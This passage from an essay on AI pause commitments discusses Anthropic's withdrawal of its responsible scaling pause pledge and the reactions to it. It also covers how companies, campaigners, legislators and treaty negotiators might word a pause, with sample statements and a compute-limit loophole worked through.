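If a careless rival is close behind, neither situation applies and Anthropic promises no delay.

Version 3.0 treats a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR found a similar speedup, with Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it used a later baseline and measured the whole company, not what one model could do. Anthropic also revised the policy four more times between April and July, so the definition may have changed. So an outsider can't easily tell whether Anthropic has reached its own trigger.

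Competition was the company's main public reason for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky adds that the pledge distorted the company's judgement of risk. If staff declared a model had crossed the next threshold, Anthropic might have to pause, perhaps for years, because it had no other plausible way to protect the model from state-backed thieves in time. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

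A pledge to pause at a threshold also works badly if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections because it could no longer show that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, it had run a large trial but still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The withdrawal is good evidence that a company's promise to pause gives little assurance when only the company can enforce it. *RSPs are pauses done right* had argued that companies would agree more readily to the strictest conditions if these applied only to future models. But postponing the conditions also made the promise fragile. It required little of Anthropic in 2023, and Anthropic withdrew it when its leaders thought they might reach the next thresholds within two years.

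Even so, Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to work together to protect models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards. It also influenced other companies and several laws. But it had little visible connection with whether Anthropic paused. The company is not known to have halted a major training run in the 29 months that the pledge lasted. Nine months after dropping the pledge, it delayed one by at least six weeks.

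Anthropic lost some trust over the change. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. Readers also disagreed about what such policies had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader pointed to an earlier description in which companies would delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if that meant only when other companies delayed too.

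Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but decided that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their reasoning is a good defence of withdrawing the pledge, and an even better argument that the exception should have been next to the promise instead of in a footnote. Anthropic seems to have become more careful since. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes the voluntary steps of November as experiments, not permanent commitments.

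### How the choice depends on who is speaking

A company loses trust if it announces a pause and then abandons it, so it should mostly announce pauses on work it has already stopped or certainly can stop. It should say when the pause ends and what would extend it. If it will resume when a rival gets close, it should say that too, after taking advice on competition law.

A campaign group has no training runs to stop, so its main risk is asking for too little. It can publish the pause it wants, the narrower one it would accept, and the compromises it would oppose. PauseAI comes close to doing this. A group would also do well to state its numerical limits separately from its aims, because the limits need regular revision while the aims change slowly.

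A legislator can choose when to publish the scope, but she can't keep it secret for long, because companies must be able to read a law before they can obey it. She could count all training compute from the day she introduces the bill, to discourage companies from rushing to finish large runs before the law takes effect. She can also put the purpose in the law and let an agency set the numbers, as Amodei suggests for his capability thresholds. The numbers would then be easier to update, but her colleagues would have to vote without knowing exactly what the pause covered.

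A treaty negotiator has a reason to keep her minimum demand private. If the other side knows she would settle for a limit on large training runs, it has little incentive to offer more. The final text needs to be public and precise, because no court can make a great power accept someone else's reading of a vague word. Some inspection details can stay confidential, so that a cheater doesn't learn where inspectors will look.

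### Two sample statements

A company that wanted to announce a partial pause might write something vague:

> For six months, we will not train significantly more powerful AI systems, except where safety requires it.

Or it might write something precise:

> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, we will use no more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train any one general-purpose model. The total includes all training of every version of that model during these six months, including pre-training and post-training, whether we or a contractor do it. Customers may keep using our existing models. An outside evaluator will check the totals each month and publish whether we have complied.

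Suppose the company trains an existing model further in ten sessions of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, releasing each result as a minor update. Together the sessions use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the frontier training run in the earlier example. Under the vague statement, the company can argue that no single update was significantly more powerful than the one before. But it would break its promise under the precise statement in the second session, which brings the total to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

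The precise statement closes this loophole because its limit applies to all versions of a model combined. If the limit had been only "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP", all ten sessions would have complied, and the company could truthfully have claimed to have kept its word. Under the vague statement, critics could at least argue that ten small improvements add up to a significant one.

The vague wording also has an advantage if the company finds a much more efficient training method. The precise statement would let the company use 10²⁵ FLOP to build a far stronger model, which the vague one would forbid on any natural reading. The company could combine the two by stating the purpose first and the limit second, and asking the evaluator to report any work that stayed within the limit but defeated the purpose. The company would then have to defend that work in public, though the statement would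 not force it to stop.
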